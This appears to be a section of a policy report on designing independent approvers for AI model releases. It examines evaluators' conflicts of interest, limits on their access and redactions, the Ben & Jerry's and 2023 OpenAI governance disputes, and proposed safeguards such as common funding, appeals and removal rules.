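The policy has a gap. According to NPR, METR uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, and acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a similar arrangement for its pilot at OpenAI. It takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

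An assessor can have a commercial interest in the outcome even if it charges no fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might receive such an offer has something to lose from a damning assessment, even if it would never sell.

Access matters more than money to nonprofits, because they can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

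The developer's control can also extend to the evaluator's conclusions. METR (2026) states at the top of its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. It is fair for a developer to check for confidential information, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

A pilot in July and August placed stricter conditions on evaluators than those OpenAI agreed to in November. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. By November, Transluce, like Apollo, had the right to tell readers when redactions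 affected its conclusions.

Under the agreement with Transluce, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, and the assessors can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to it. Reaching the committee matters more than any right to publish, because the committee can halt a release. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

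OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this control over people and access as incompatible with true independence. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public. Screening is reasonable for anyone who will see secret code, but a developer could use it to exclude a critic. A neutral body could do the security checks instead.

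The teams are small for the work. Apollo's has six people, and only three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site. According to Mother Jones, the three had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was overconfident. The three still found a serious problem, but a team that small couldn't examine every important release from several developers.

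### Mission guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that approvers will give in. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter argue that approvers may also overuse their power, hurting both investors and their own cause. They write about "mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a company's mission. Guardians don't answer to investors or share their losses, so little restrains them if their judgement is bad.

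#### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a group of independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled disagreements privately. In July 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract, although Unilever objected.

Boycotts followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and the directors and the company went to court. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. The directors' decision ended up securing sales they had considered contrary to their mission.

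Fried and Reiter also point to billions of dollars in lost market value, the resignation of Unilever's chief executive and the company's decision to spin off its ice cream business. These are less convincing as effects of the dispute. Unilever angered many investors in early 2022 with a failed £50 billion bid for a consumer health business, and it could have had many other reasons to spin off ice cream.

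#### OpenAI in November 2023

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that the board then reversed its decision and most of the directors who had fired him left. They think the directors nearly cost the investors their whole investment and may have made OpenAI less safe, because safety-minded researchers later left, some to start competing companies.

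Eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But the directors' failed dismissal of Altman may not have caused all of these departures. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team on controlling superintelligent AI, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. If the directors were right about Altman, some of the eight might have left anyway.

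#### What two cases can show

Neither case was a refusal to release a new product. Ben & Jerry's directors came closest, but they were withdrawing an existing product from one market over a political dispute, not over safety. OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive. Transformer reports that they accused him of misleading them, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. The distrust may have grown because the Deployment Safety Board was bypassed, but no reporting shows that the directors were trying to stop a particular model.

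Two cases are also too few to tell how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter say these are the only two companies whose guardians were fully insulated from investors, so both known examples ended in a crisis. But a guardian who quietly persuades managers to wait a month is less likely to be reported than a crisis. Ben & Jerry's directors had also held their powers for two decades before the public breakdown. OpenAI's current committee has requested delays to models without any known revolt by staff or investors.

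A broader definition might also enlarge the sample to include the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which largely chooses its own board and has long controlled the drug company Novo Nordisk with a minority of its shares. But the foundation loses money when the company does badly, a restraint that Fried and Reiter's guardians lack.

The cases do support a narrower warning about drastic powers and poor explanations. OpenAI's directors replaced the company's chief executive and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". They were asking employees to accept a decision that threatened their jobs and the value of their shares, without giving them details to judge it by. An approver that can delay one model, or approve its release with conditions, has less need for such drastic action.

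Fried and Reiter favour the "kill switch" that lets Anthropic's shareholders end the Trust, and expect it to stop the trustees from doing too much. But investors could also threaten to use it against a justified refusal, so trustees who are subject to it aren't fully independent.

### Whether outsiders have enough leverage and expertise

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that formal control gives outsiders much real power. Start-ups depend on investors' money, computing power from large technology companies and their founders' knowledge. Anyone who can withdraw one of these can put pressure on the outsiders, however many board seats the outsiders hold. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if they think the company would otherwise collapse.

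OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this description better than it fits the view that its directors had too much power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion also gave many employees a financial reason to want him back.

That leverage depends on having somewhere else to go. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit board would have had no say over the models they built there, but a legal approval rule covering both companies would still have applied. Developers could threaten to move abroad or lobby for the law's repeal, but both would take longer than changing employers. Weiss's argument is therefore much stronger against approvers that a company creates for itself than against those created by law.

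Weiss also questions whether outside approvers would be competent enough. Companies can make unsafe decisions because nobody recognises a danger, as well as because of conflicts of interest. Outsiders may have purer motives than founders but know much less about the technology, so letting them decide could remove a bias but lead to more mistakes. The people who know the most usually also have the biggest stake in the release.

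This argument applies most strongly to part-time trustees or directors who read management's reports. An approver with its own engineers and the right to run its own tests could close much of the gap. Weiss relies mainly on theory and on how start-ups usually work, and doesn't measure whether well-staffed outsiders make worse decisions. The argument is still a good reason to judge an approver by its staff and access as well as its formal powers.

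An approver's staff would also have work after launch. In *Board Oversight of AI*, an opinion piece about companies that use AI, Erpenbach warns that people may gradually come to rely on an approved system for a different role while its paperwork stays in order.

### Design choices for an independent approver

The evidence favours some design choices much more strongly than others, but none of it comes from a fully independent approver of AI systems.

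| Choice | Arrangement that the evidence favours | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Someone other than the developer assigns the reviewers, at random if enough are qualified | The Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Who pays | A common fund pays a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result | The Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Staff | The approver employs its own experts and has a second team repeat some tests | The Gujarat trial for re-checks; analogy with Boeing for separate employment |
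| Access | The approver learns of every planned release and can talk to employees without the developer choosing them | The bypassed safety board and evaluators' contracts; no comparison of different rules |
| Protection from dismissal | The developer can't punish approvers or employees who inform them | Surveys and inquiries at Boeing; the OpenAI dismissals are disputed |
| Published reasons | The approver explains refusals and approvals, leaving out dangerous details | Mostly argument; the 2023 crisis shows the cost of saying little |
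| Appeal | A separate body reviews a disputed decision by a fixed deadline | Analogy with courts and other regulators |
| Removal | A neutral body can remove an approver for misconduct or incompetence, but not for an unpopular decision | Analogy, and two cases of guardians in conflict with investors |

Random assignment would be hard to copy at first because few teams can evaluate a frontier model. If an authority had three qualified teams and one had recently worked for the developer, only two would remain, though the authority could still choose between them without asking the developer. Steady fees from a common fund might also attract more evaluators, because they could hire staff before knowing which developer would invite them.

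The fund should cover computing power as well as salaries. Otherwise a reviewer that takes no money from the developer might still depend on it for the reviewer's most expensive resource. Developers could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue, and an authority they don't control would set the fees. Gujarat's results don't show how high the fees should be for AI, but they suggest that a fee too low to cover proper tests encourages false ones.

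Secret designs are a harder problem. A developer can reasonably insist that an approver's staff work on its premises, pass security checks and face penalties for leaks. But the developer shouldn't decide what counts as a leak when the approver's work is at stake. A neutral investigator could examine alleged breaches, and written rules could set out in advance what employees may discuss with the approver and how.

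An appeal could correct an approver's bad refusal without giving investors the power to dismiss the approver. The appeal body would need access to the confidential evidence and a short deadline, and the model would stay unreleased until the body decided. Its members would also have to be independent of the developer, which could otherwise pressure them instead of the approver.

Approvers should be removed only for failures that go beyond one decision, such as taking gifts, ignoring evidence or repeatedly missing deadlines. They could serve a single fixed term, so that they wouldn't have to please anyone to be reappointed. They would also need some restriction on later jobs with developers, since the hope of a well-paid position can influence even approvers whose current jobs are secure.
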